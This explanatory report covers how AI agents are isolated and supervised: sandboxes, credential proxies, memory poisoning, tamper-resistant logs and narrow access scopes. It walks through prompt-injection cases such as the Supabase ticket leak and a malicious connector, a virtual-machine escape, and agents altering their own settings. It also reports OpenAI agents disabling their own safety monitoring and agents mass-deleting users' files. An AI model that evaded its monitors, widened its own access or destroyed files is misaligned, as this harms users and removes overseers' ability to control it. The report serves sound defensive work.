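Anthropic uses each method in a different product. In claude.ai, the company's chat service, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, in a gVisor container that lasts for one session. The code can't damage the user's computer because it never runs there. Before the launch, Anthropic's security work went mostly into protecting its own servers and isolating customers from one another. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and can't use the files on the user's disk.

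Claude Code runs on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks, users were paying less attention to these permission requests. Anthropic then added a sandbox built on Seatbelt and bubblewrap, in which commands can write only inside the project folder and have no network access by default. The number of permission requests fell by 84% in the company's own use, though this figure doesn't measure how many attacks the sandbox prevented.

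Anthropic's documentation says Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and applies only to shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading and editing files run outside it, as do local connectors, so a rule that stops a command from reading a file doesn't stop the built-in reading tool. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code normally runs the commands without it, but it can be set to exit instead. For unattended work, Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the command sandbox is not enough by itself and recommends running all of Claude Code inside a stronger boundary. An email assistant built the same way would also need that boundary, because its local mail connector would run outside the sandbox.

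Many Cowork users can't judge whether a shell command is dangerous, so Anthropic gave the product a full virtual machine on the user's computer, using Apple's and Microsoft's hypervisors. The company's rule is to isolate an agent more strictly when its users are less able to oversee it. This rule suits code better than email, since someone who can't read a shell command may still notice that an email is going to the wrong person.

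### Why file and network limits need each other

A sandbox that limits only file access lets a program send out anything it is allowed to read. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* warns that if a sandbox limits only network access, an agent under an attacker's control could easily escape it and regain network access.

An agent could widen its access by changing files that other software uses later. Claude Code lets users switch off the file limits and keep the network limits, but its documentation warns that a command could then alter startup files or Claude Code's own settings and so gain more access on the next run. A project's own settings can't switch off the file limits, so a downloaded project can't remove them. NVIDIA's three mandatory controls follow the same reasoning. They block connections to arbitrary sites, writes outside the working folder, and changes by the agent to its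 own configuration.

Limiting which files the table-making program can access interferes with the briefing as little as limiting its network access does, because it needs only the search results and a place to save its output.

### What changed when Cowork's agent loop moved out

The agent loop is the part of the harness that passes text to the model and carries out its tool calls. In the first version of Cowork, the loop ran inside the virtual machine, along with the code that Claude wrote, and no program outside the virtual machine was allowed to run a command without the sandbox. Claude Code has such a program, and a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can cause it to run a command outside the sandbox.

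With the agent loop inside the virtual machine, Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host computer and left code execution in the virtual machine, so Claude can now keep responding and help the user find the fault. The company says the change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still restricts the code.

That is fair for the code. But according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, the part on the host also reads and writes files in connected folders, fetches web pages and runs local connectors. Permission checks in the application now govern these actions, whereas previously the hypervisor also separated them from the computer. A mistake in the checks can therefore expose more than before. Pirch and colleagues criticised a similar arrangement in OpenClaw-type agents.

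Anthropic moved local connectors out of the virtual machine and onto the host because they were hard to audit there, broke when the virtual machine was updated, and sometimes needed to work with databases or other programs on the host. It now treats them like any other software a user installs, and company administrators can disable them. On the host, a malicious connector, such as the fake Postmark one, could read the user's other files as well as the mail it handles. Inside the virtual machine, it could still have read the mail, but only those files in shared folders.

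In October 2026 the virtual machine itself moved. *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026) reproduces an explanation by Rieseberg, who works at Anthropic, that users disliked the virtual machine's effect on disk space, battery life and speed, and that their tasks stopped when they closed their laptops. One user, davidellett, in *[BUG] Claude Desktop spawns 1.8 GB Hyper-V VM on every launch*, had complained that it started even for people who only wanted to chat.

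Since 6 October, new Cowork tasks on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans have run in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on web, desktop, and mobile* says subscribers on these plans can't switch back. When a task needs a local file, the desktop app sends a copy, but only from folders the user has connected.

Code that breaks out of the virtual machine no longer reaches the user's computer, which improves security. But files that a program could once have processed locally now go to Anthropic's servers. Users who regard the provider as a threat are only somewhat worse off, because the model already received whatever Claude read.

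The cloud session can still reach the user's computer through the local connectors, browser use and "computer use" listed in Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*. In computer use, Claude clicks and types on the user's screen. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that computer use has no sandbox and isn't limited to connected folders. It also says that isolation limits where Claude's code runs, not what Claude reads or does with the access it has. Moving the session to the cloud therefore doesn't change what the assistant can do in the mailbox.

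### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

Any code that runs alongside a token may be able to read it. Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents in the cloud, originally ran code that Claude generated in the same container as the credentials, according to hi120ki's *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*. An attacker therefore only had to make the agent read them. Anthropic has since separated the two by keeping the OAuth tokens in a vault and sending connector calls through a proxy.

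The desktop version of Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords and keys. The virtual machine receives a token with narrower permissions, valid only for a single session. An administrator who suspects an attack can revoke this token to cut off the agent without locking out the user.

Like Cloudflare's sandboxes, Claude Code's web version uses a proxy to add credentials, in this case for GitHub, where programmers store and share code. A program in the sandbox sends its request with a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. The proxy checks the credential and the contents of the request, for example whether it would change only the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the project). It attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request only if these checks pass.

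For other encrypted services, the proxy would first have to decrypt each request. Anthropic's deployment guide describes a simpler alternative, a dedicated tool that passes the agent's request to a service outside the sandbox. That service uses the credential to contact the website. A mail connector can work this way, so the agent's code never needs to contact the mail provider directly.

NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task needs, preferably as short-lived tokens. It also advises deleting and recreating sandboxes regularly, because old ones accumulate cached credentials and private files. For a personal assistant that runs for months, following this advice means deciding which memories to keep and where to store them.

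Hiding a credential doesn't stop an attacker from misusing the access it provides. If the stranger's invitation causes the assistant to email private correspondence, the connector still supplies the valid token. Hiding it does, however, limit the attacker to acting through the agent, and only until somebody stops the agent, whereas a thief with a copied token could keep using the mailbox from another computer. The GitHub proxy also checks what each request would do. To do the same, a mail proxy would need rules about messages and recipients.

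### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

When a programmer opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether they trust it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of flaws, including three that let code run before the user had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings while starting up, and those settings could specify commands to run automatically. Someone who downloaded a stranger's project just to review it could therefore run the stranger's commands before Claude Code asked whether they trusted it.

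Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts before it reads or acts on a project's settings. The command sandbox would not have been a reliable safeguard, since Claude Code runs such automatic commands outside it with the user's full access. A less serious problem lasted longer. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could restore Claude's ability to retry blocked commands outside the sandbox, even if the user had turned it off in their own settings.

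Anthropic advises developers to treat opening a project or loading its configuration like a request from the internet, even though the files are already on the user's disk. The same advice applies to personal assistants that load add-ons. Users extend OpenClaw with "skills", which are packages of instructions that can include programs. Pirch and colleagues report that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026. An assistant that runs part of a skill before asking the user about it would repeat Claude Code's mistake.

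### Do standard components hold up better?

Anthropic concluded from its own incidents that "the weakest layer is the one you built yourself". The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp (a Linux filter for system calls) had been dependable, while the company's own allowlist proxy had let files leave Cowork. Its explanation is that well-resourced attackers have been testing the standard components for far longer than AI agents have existed.

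Two other flaws fit this pattern. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) describes one in the Windows service Anthropic wrote to manage Cowork's virtual machine. The service ran with the highest system privileges and didn't check a folder properly, so someone with an ordinary account on the computer could gain more privileges. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026) describes a flaw in how Claude Code handled extra working copies of a project, which could let code run outside the sandbox. Later versions fixed both.

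Anthropic's record covers only a few products, but other new agent software has had similar problems. Pirch and colleagues counted more than 100 catalogued vulnerabilities in OpenClaw between November 2025 and May 2026, five of them critical. Some developers respond by putting a separate sandbox around the agent instead of changing it, because adding security to an existing agent is difficult and error-prone.

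CVE-2026-46331 complicates Anthropic's conclusion because the flaw was in the Linux kernel, which is some of the most standard software there is. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports that researchers at Accomplish AI used it in July 2026 to get out of Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac. The flaw gave the agent full control inside the virtual machine, including use of a writable connection to the Mac's files that was meant only for the virtual machine's administrator account. The agent could then read and change any file the logged-in user could, including SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and credentials for cloud services. The researchers estimated that about 500,000 Mac users had been exposed.

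A standard component failed here, so Anthropic's finding has an exception. But the kernel flaw alone would have given the agent control of only the virtual machine. The wider damage came from the connection to the host's files, which Anthropic had set up as part of Cowork. The hypervisor seems to have worked as configured. Anthropic had written in May that only the user's chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder on the host were visible inside the virtual machine. If the researchers are right, an agent with full control of the virtual machine could see more than that.

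In this case, the keychain may have protected Cowork's own credentials, but people also keep keys in ordinary files, and those files were accessible.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" without a direct fix, according to The Next Web, and the next version of Cowork ran in the cloud by default. *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls this a partial mitigation. The Next Web advises anyone who still runs Cowork locally to restrict file sharing and tighten the protections on shared folders. A kernel flaw could still affect the cloud version, but the machines at risk would be Anthropic's, and the company can update those without waiting for hundreds of thousands of users to update theirs.

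Well-tested components are still a sensible choice, provided the operator keeps them up to date and assumes that one will eventually fail. When one does, the damage depends on what the operator has shared with the sandbox. If Cowork's virtual machine had been connected only to the two folders Anthropic described, the same kernel flaw would probably have exposed little beyond them.

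## What should the agent be allowed to write, and who should keep the logs?

An agent confined to a single folder can still do harm through what it writes there. It can ruin the user's documents, leave behind a file that other software acts on, or save something to its long-term memory that misleads it weeks later. The user needs a reliable record of what happened, so the agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log.

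### Limiting damage to the user's files

Agents can destroy files without an attacker. A Claude agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's entire syllabus and a year of lecture notes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that rate, a user who took ten seconds to react would have lost nearly 5,000 files.

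An agent can usually write only inside one folder, called its workspace. Anthropic's Cowork adds finer control by letting the user connect a folder as read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. For the meeting briefing, the user could connect existing notes as read-only and give the assistant a separate, empty folder for its draft.

Read-only access would have saved the lecture notes, but the agent couldn't have renumbered them. A no-delete mode suits renumbering better, although an agent that can write to a document can presumably still overwrite its contents. The user also needs a backup, or should let the agent work on a copy.

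Folder limits are easy to get wrong. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another file or folder, so a link inside the workspace can lead outside it. Anthropic warns that the software has to follow the link and check where it leads, because checking only the link's own location would let the agent out. Companies can also restrict which folders their employees may connect.

These modes apply only to files on disk, so they would not have protected Yue's emails.

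### Files that other software trusts

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that coding agents seldom had to break their sandboxes. An agent usually only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe. The outside program becomes a confused deputy, meaning that it has permissions the agent lacks and takes its input from a file the agent wrote.

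Office assistants have the same weakness. In one of the ReLeak flaws, Copilot only had to save a document, and the data leaked later, when Microsoft's servers processed the document.

Some settings files can run commands automatically, such as those a command-line shell reads when it starts. Confining writes to the workspace, one of NVIDIA's mandatory controls, stops the agent from changing such files elsewhere. But a workspace can also contain them, like the project settings that Claude Code once acted on without consent. A harness should therefore keep these files read-only even in a writable folder, and programs outside the sandbox should treat anything the agent has written as untrusted.

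### How a saved memory can mislead the agent later

An injected instruction normally affects an agent only while it is in the agent's context. If the agent saves it to long-term memory, it can return in later sessions, after the original email is gone. Researchers call this memory poisoning. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker needs only one successful write.

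Text can get into memory in several ways. The agent may save something on request, or save anything that seems relevant under its standing instructions. The harness may condense a long session into a summary, and some agents turn a finished task into a procedure for next time. Dash and colleagues report that agents typically store whatever the model selects, without a check. Filters for prompt injection give only partial protection, because false information doesn't have to look like an instruction. If the stranger's invitation contains a wrong contact detail, for instance, the assistant might save that detail and use it long after the meeting.

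*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes an email that falsely claims the user prefers to have invoices forwarded to an outside address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference might forward every later one.

To measure how long such an effect lasts, Yang and colleagues planted a single item in a tool result and followed an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna through later tasks, testing five memory systems. When the planted text was simple, the agent acted on it in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on the system. Four of the five systems stored some version of the text almost every time. They differed more in how often they retrieved it, from a third of later tasks to nine in ten. In a separate test, the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 ordinary conversations. The planted text then had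 less effect in all five systems, probably because it competed with other memories for retrieval.

Some companies already try to plant memories in ordinary users' assistants. In February 2026, Microsoft reported more than 50 prompts for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. They were meant to make an assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The aim was promotion rather than theft, and the count doesn't show how many assistants followed the prompts.

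### Checking memories and recording where they came from

Software can check a memory when the agent saves it, retrieves it, or is about to act on it. Anthropic expects classifiers that run at the start of a session to become more common, because an agent reloads its saved memories, instruction files and connected folders each time it starts. These classifiers would make mistakes, as the ones that screen incoming mail do. *MemPoison* (2026) tested several families of memory defence and found that none fully protected against memory poisoning at every stage.

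Another approach is to label each memory with its source and limit what the agent may do with memories from outside. Agents constantly summarise what they read, so the labels have to carry over to the new text. *ClawMMU* (2026) therefore gives a derived note the lowest trust level of any of its sources. If the assistant summarises the user's own notes together with a stranger's email, the summary counts as untrusted. The idea goes back to an integrity rule that Biba published in 1977.

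*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested whether showing such labels to the model is enough or whether the harness has to enforce them. Six models each worked through 60 simulated sessions as an office assistant that paid invoices and sent reports. Some of the documents they read contained planted items, such as a false bank account, and 1 to 40 sessions later the assistant received a request that depended on the same detail. When the harness enforced the labels, an untrusted memory couldn't start an action. If the agent tried to use an untrusted value in an action, the harness showed the user the value's source and asked for confirmation.

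The table gives the share of 150 planted items that later caused a wrong action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown to the model | Labels enforced by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

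Labels alone worked for four of the models. In all 990 cases where a model saw both a trusted and an untrusted entry and used one of them, it chose the trusted one. When only an untrusted entry was available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never acted on it, Terra did in about two-thirds of cases, and Llama did in nearly all. Motwani concludes that enforcement is still worthwhile because an operator can't be sure in advance how a model will behave, and an update could change its behavior.

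Llama's remaining 5% came entirely from the simulated user wrongly approving one in ten bad confirmation requests. When the user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15%. The zeros in the table also call for some caution, because the planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, and the tasks were synthetic.

### What these checks cost when nobody is attacking

A real supplier may also email new bank details, and the harness can't distinguish these from details planted by an attacker. With no attacker present, enforcement reduced the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user from between 89% and 100% without a defence to 86% for every model.

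The figure is identical because of how the test was designed. Fifteen legitimate facts came from outside, and each required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. That made 15 exchanges over 105 requests, or about 14%. After each exchange, the harness treated the fact as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of different outside facts the agent relies on, so an assistant that deals with many new people would ask more often than one that pays the same suppliers each month. Motwani also assumed that the user always knew the right answer, but a real user might look it up in the same fraudulent email that prompted the question.

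Showing the labels without enforcing them was more annoying for users of the cautious models. Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku completed only 70% to 75% of requests without help, because the harness kept merging the user's answers with untrusted notes on the same subject. The merged entry counted as untrusted, so the model asked the same question again. A lowest-trust rule like *ClawMMU*'s can evidently mark the user's own statements as untrusted unless the harness stores trusted and untrusted memories separately.

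Motwani also had untrusted memories expire after 20 sessions, which limits how long a planted item can stay in memory but also deletes legitimate facts. Source labels were more clearly useful for cleanup. When the harness withdrew the malicious documents at the end of a run, the labels let it remove every planted item that remained. Without labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved items stayed in memory, because the agent's notes didn't record which document they came from. The test didn't measure how many good memories the cleanup also removed.

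Checks that ask a model to judge each memory can withhold memories without good reason. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences on ordinary conversations without attacks. One of them, a check on retrieved memories, withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason for only two. The check used 3.0% more tokens, the units of text that a model processes. It had no detectable effect on answer accuracy, but the study was small and could have missed a loss of two or three percentage points. The questions also may not have depended on the withheld memories, so unchanged accuracy doesn't mean those memories were useless.

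### Why the agent shouldn't keep its own record

If an agent can edit its own log, a clean log is weak evidence that the agent behaved well. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, agents running on its models weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. An attacker who controls an agent has an obvious reason to do the same.

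The program that writes the log should therefore run outside the agent's sandbox, and the storage should be append-only, so that new entries can be added but old ones can't be changed or removed. Each entry can also include a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the data) of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes from that point on. An attacker who took over the whole log could recompute the chain, so it helps to keep a copy of the log, or at least the latest hash, on another system.

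### What an accurate log can miss

As Anthropic notes, even an accurate log may not reveal a theft, because it records only an authorised call. If the stranger's invitation made the assistant put private correspondence in the briefing, the log entry would look the same as for a harmless briefing. It would show that the assistant emailed the meeting's attendees with a valid token, as the user had asked.

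To tell the two apart, an investigator would need the text of the message and a record of where each part came from. GAAP keeps a log of disclosures. But a log with the text of every message the assistant handles duplicates much of the mailbox, so anyone with access to the log can read that mail. If the storage is append-only, the user can't delete private details from it. Recording only times, tools and recipients avoids most of this exposure, but leaves investigators without most of the evidence they need.

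Other agents may also read the logs to help with an investigation, and the instructions in a logged malicious email could mislead them. Anthropic faced the same risk when staff shared the phishing prompt on Slack, and concluded that investigation tools are "also an attack surface". An agent that reads logs should therefore have no access to email or any other tool that could send data out.

### When isolation shuts out the security team

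Many companies run endpoint detection and response software, which monitors the programs on employees' computers for signs of an attack. Corporate security teams evaluating Cowork asked Anthropic why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also hid its activity from the software, which could detect only a single opaque process. Anthropic lists this among the risks it had missed.

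It currently lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring. The difference matters most for fast mistakes, because an administrator who downloads the log an hour later can't stop an agent that deletes 48,000 files in under two minutes.

Letting monitoring software look inside the sandbox would weaken the protection its isolation provides. The alternative is to monitor the boundary, which all the agent's requests for files and connections must cross. This shows what goes in and out, but not what the programs inside are doing.

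### Airlock: a supervisor the agent can't reach

Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues published in November 2026, puts both the rules and the log at that boundary. The supervisor, the software that enforces the rules, runs in its own virtual machine, which the hardware protects from the agent's machine and from the host computer. The agent's machine has no disk or network connection of its own, so it has to send every request to the supervisor, which checks it, adds any credential it needs, and logs it.

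Airlock's design should keep the rules, the credentials and the log out of the agent's reach even if the agent takes over its virtual machine, as long as the hardware, the firmware and all the software in the supervisor's machine work correctly. If an attacker also takes over the supervisor's machine, the rules and any later records can no longer be trusted. The earlier records survive because Airlock copies them to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service outside the device.

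Airlock logs the policies in force, decisions about files, new connections, and name lookups. It records every file that the agent creates, renames or deletes, but condenses reads and writes into one entry per open file. A new encrypted web connection waits until the outside ledger has stored its record, because nobody can take back data once it has been sent. Other records reach the ledger within seconds, so an attacker who captured the supervisor could erase only the most recent of them. When nothing is happening, Airlock still writes an entry every ten seconds, so an auditor can tell an idle agent from a stopped log.

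Airlock also doesn't eliminate covert channels. An agent working with a malicious host could still signal to it through the timing of its actions. Files on the disk need separate protection against anyone reading them or swapping in an older version. The log doesn't trace everything the agent computes.

No commercial processor yet had the Arm security features that Airlock requires, so Abdollahi and colleagues approximated them in software on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a low-cost development board. OpenClaw, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, carried out 12 tasks six times in each setup. The baseline was an existing sandbox with the agent and supervisor in one protected virtual machine, so the results measure the overhead of separating the two rather than the overhead of sandboxing as a whole.

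| Setup | Average time per task | Increase over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and supervisor in one virtual machine | 85.7 seconds | None |
| Airlock without the outside ledger | 91.4 seconds | 7% |
| Airlock with the outside ledger | 95.0 seconds | 11% |

Work on the device itself took 33% longer with Airlock, even without the ledger, but users would notice less of a delay because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. In separate tests, data moved between the two virtual machines at less than half the baseline speed. Most file operations slowed by 14% or less, although writes that had to reach the disk immediately took two and a half times as long. The delay from the ledger came almost entirely from about 15 new connections per task, each of which waited roughly a quarter of a second.

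The 7% figure is rough. The agent took a different number of steps from run to run, and the tasks that used the disk most finished 4% faster with Airlock, probably by chance. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware. They didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct.

If the assistant sent the meeting briefing under Airlock, the ledger would prove that it had connected to the mail provider at a particular time. The ledger wouldn't contain the message or the recipients' names. Those would be in the mailbox's Sent folder, where the assistant could delete them if its token allowed it to delete mail.

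## How narrow can access be made, and when should the user be asked?

If the assistant's token lets it delete mail, the assistant can delete the messages it has sent, even if its code is isolated. A narrower token would prevent this, because the mail provider enforces the token's limits. The connector could also prevent it by checking each call against a rule before passing it on. If neither the token's limits nor the rule can determine whether an action is acceptable, the harness can ask the user.

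*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) applies least privilege to five things: which tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, which values the call contains (such as a recipient), how much of the result goes back to the model, and how much authority a helper agent receives. Access scopes mostly control which kinds of call an agent can make, but in the meeting example the danger is in the recipients and text of a single email.

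### What Google's and Microsoft's scopes can express

Google publishes separate lists of scopes for Gmail and Calendar. Microsoft calls its equivalents permissions and offers them through Graph, the shared interface to its office services.

| Limit | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail without sending it | Yes | Yes, sending is a separate permission |
| Read mail headers but not the message text | Yes | Yes |
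| Write drafts without sending them | No, the drafting scope also allows sending | Sending is a separate permission |
| Only one folder, date range or set of recipients | No Gmail scope does this | Administrators can limit some apps to chosen mailboxes |
| See when the user is busy, but no event details | Yes | A "basic" permission leaves out event descriptions and attachments |
| Change only calendars that the app created | Yes | No |

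The separate sending permission appears in Microsoft's *Configure API permissions*, and the headers-only one in a third-party catalogue by Merill, in *Mail.ReadBasic*.

Some of these limits would help with the briefing. Microsoft's basic calendar permission would keep the stranger's meeting description from the assistant. However, Microsoft doesn't list the title among the excluded fields, and in the Gemini study the title carried injected text. Gmail's "modify" scope lets an app read, write and send mail but not bypass the trash to delete it permanently, so a mistake like the one in Yue's inbox would be easier to undo.

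Developers don't always ask for the narrowest scope. *OAuthHub* (2026) found that the scheduling service Doodle fetched whole calendar events, including titles and descriptions, but displayed only the free and busy times. The paper attributes this to Google's scopes being too coarse, which is only partly right. Google offers a scope for availability alone. But Doodle also creates events, and Google has no scope for adding events to a user's existing calendar without also allowing the app to change or delete them.

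### Limits that the connector has to add

A connector can enforce finer rules than the mail provider's scopes allow. Considus, a small software company, makes one for the encrypted mail service Proton and explains the connector's design in *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026).

The connector has three settings. With "readonly", the agent gets no tool that can change mail or files. With "organise", it can file, label and draft messages, but it doesn't get the five tools that send mail. With "full", it gets every tool. The developer prefers removing a tool to refusing its use because a refusal appears in the conversation, where the model may generate arguments against it.

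If the user allows sending, the connector records where each email address appeared. The agent can write to an address only if it appeared in a message's sender, recipient or reply fields, or if the user has added it to a settings file that the agent can't edit. This excludes addresses found only in the body or an attachment, so it blocks a common injected instruction, which tells the agent to forward mail to an address given in the text. It wouldn't protect the briefing from the stranger, who is a genuine correspondent and so has an allowed address.

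The connector also asks for confirmation before sending, but the developer calls this "a speed bump and not a wall". The agent itself reports that the user has agreed, so a deceived agent could report this falsely. This account comes from the developer and includes no test results, though it is unusually clear about the limits of each defence.

General-purpose software often doesn't check whether each action an agent takes is allowed. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several agent frameworks and found that they limit which tools an agent can use but don't, by default, authorise each call. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without determining what the agent is allowed to do there.

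### Broad database rights: the Supabase case

Supabase hosts databases for app developers and publishes a connector for those databases. In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an agent using this connector could leak a whole database. Willison (2025) called this another example of the lethal trifecta in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

In the demonstration, a developer asked the agent in Cursor, a code editor, to list the latest customer support tickets. One ticket contained an instruction from the customer who filed it. The agent followed the instruction, read private data from elsewhere in the database and wrote it into the ticket, where the customer could see it.

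The database had row-level security, which restricts each user to certain records, but the agent connected through a service role, an account exempt from those restrictions. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) therefore argues that the connector didn't bypass the database's protections. That is technically correct, but the protections still didn't limit which records the agent could access. Supabase said it knew of no customer who had lost data this way.

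Supabase had already added warnings around query results and experimented with classifiers, which reduced the risk without eliminating it. It now also recommends a read-only mode by default, which runs queries through a database account that can't write. This mode would have prevented the leak in the demonstration, because the agent couldn't have written to the ticket. But the agent could still have read every customer's records and might have leaked them through another tool. Anthropic's advice that companies can deploy a read-only agent "far more broadly" than one that writes therefore applies better to the risk of damage than to the risk of leaks.

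Supabase's main recommendation is never to connect an agent to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. Developers can use a test copy instead, but a personal assistant needs the user's real contacts and appointments to be useful. For a contacts database, the nearest substitute is a read-only account that can see only the necessary columns and remains subject to row-level security. Capping the rows returned per query would add some protection. The briefing needs only a handful of contact records, so a cap of ten wouldn't interfere with it, but the connector would also have to limit repeated queries, or the agent could collect the whole database ten rows at a time.

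### MiniScope and the smallest set of permissions

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a system that starts with no permissions and works out what each task needs.

The agent first submits a list of its planned calls. MiniScope uses the services' public documentation to determine which calls each scope allows, then arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, where a broader scope allows all the calls of a narrower one and more. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 possible calls can be authorised through more than one branch of this hierarchy, so picking the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best combination.

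MiniScope weights each scope by the number of calls it allows, then uses a solver to find the set with the lowest total weight that covers every call in the plan. If the user hasn't already granted those scopes, MiniScope prompts them to allow the scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse. It then checks every call and attaches the real credential only if the call falls within the granted scopes.

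A user might ask the assistant to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. If the assistant plans to follow that instruction, it needs permission to delete, so MiniScope asks the user, who can refuse. In tests, this checking made tasks take 1–6% longer. When Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the scopes instead, commercial models found the best set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%.

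They also applied the solver to real products. In late 2025, ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 kinds of call, although its advertised read-only functions needed only 32. The extra calls included ones that change and delete mail. Claude's Gmail connector requested only what it needed.

For the briefing, the solver would probably choose permission to read events, mail and contacts, and to send mail. That is narrower than a typical connector's access, since the assistant couldn't delete anything. But it would still let the assistant send someone's private correspondence to the stranger. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope gives no guarantee against an attack that stays within the granted scopes, such as the same call with a different recipient.

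A task sometimes has no single narrowest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from Google's and Microsoft's published permission tables and looked for sufficient sets that couldn't be made any narrower. About 30% of the Microsoft tasks and 3% of the Google ones had several such sets, none contained in another. For example, to read project details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an app can use either a scope that allows 286 methods, some of which change data, or a read-only scope that allows 565. Counting methods, as MiniScope's measure does, would favour the scope that can change data. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. The percentages describe the permission tables, and nobody knows how often real assistants meet such tasks.

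### Who can see the result, and who can change the tool

OpenAI advises administrators on which app actions to enable for people who use Lockdown Mode. It ranks these actions largely by whether an attacker could see their effects.

It rates every action in an untrusted app as high risk, including reading, presumably because even a search request reveals something to the app's operator. Writing through a trusted app is high risk if outsiders might see the result, and medium risk if only people the user trusts can see it. Reading through a trusted app is less risky than writing but still medium risk, because it can supply the data that another action leaks. By this standard, adding a private appointment is medium risk and emailing the briefing to a stranger is high risk, although Google and Microsoft would each authorise both with ordinary scopes.

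A remote tool may also stop being trustworthy after the user approves it, because its operator can change it. To address this, Anthropic continues to review the connectors in its directory. It recommends treating any others as untrusted and trying them on fake data first. Such a trial wouldn't have exposed the fake Postmark connector, which behaved properly for 15 versions.

A narrow token limits the damage if a connector turns malicious after the user approves it. A remote calendar connector whose token covers only free and busy times can't reveal whom the user is meeting, but a connector with permission to read all mail can copy all of it.

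### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies to the whole assistant rather than to single tools. It lists three properties: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent may have any two within a session. If it needs all three, it shouldn't act without supervision, such as a person's approval.

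Meta's rule extends the lethal trifecta by counting any change an agent makes as dangerous, so it also covers deleting mail and creating false appointments. In Meta's example, an email assistant can comply by reading mail only from trusted senders, by having no access to private data, or by sending mail only if the recipient is trusted or a person has checked the draft.

The meeting briefing has all three properties. The stranger wrote the invitation, the mailbox and contacts are private, and the assistant sends the result.

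| Property given up | How the assistant would work | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input | It ignores the stranger's description and mail from unknown senders | The briefing misses the stranger's side, and a trusted colleague may have forwarded hostile text |
| Private data | It uses only the invitation and public web pages | The user could have found most of this in a few minutes |
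| Acting without approval | It writes a draft, which the user reads and sends | The user may not read it carefully |

Sending only to trusted recipients wouldn't work here, because the briefing has to go to the stranger. A draft that the user reviews and sends is the best of these options, and it takes the user perhaps a minute. Gmail's scopes can't enforce a draft-only limit, since the scope for writing drafts also allows sending, so the connector has to enforce it, as the one from Considus does in its "organise" setting. The product also has to block other ways of sending data out, because an image in the assistant's answer can do so without any email.

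Meta defines a new session as one with an empty context. That definition is too broad for an assistant with long-term memory, because text that a stranger planted in one session can return in the next. For the session to be new, the harness must also leave out memories that came from outside sources.

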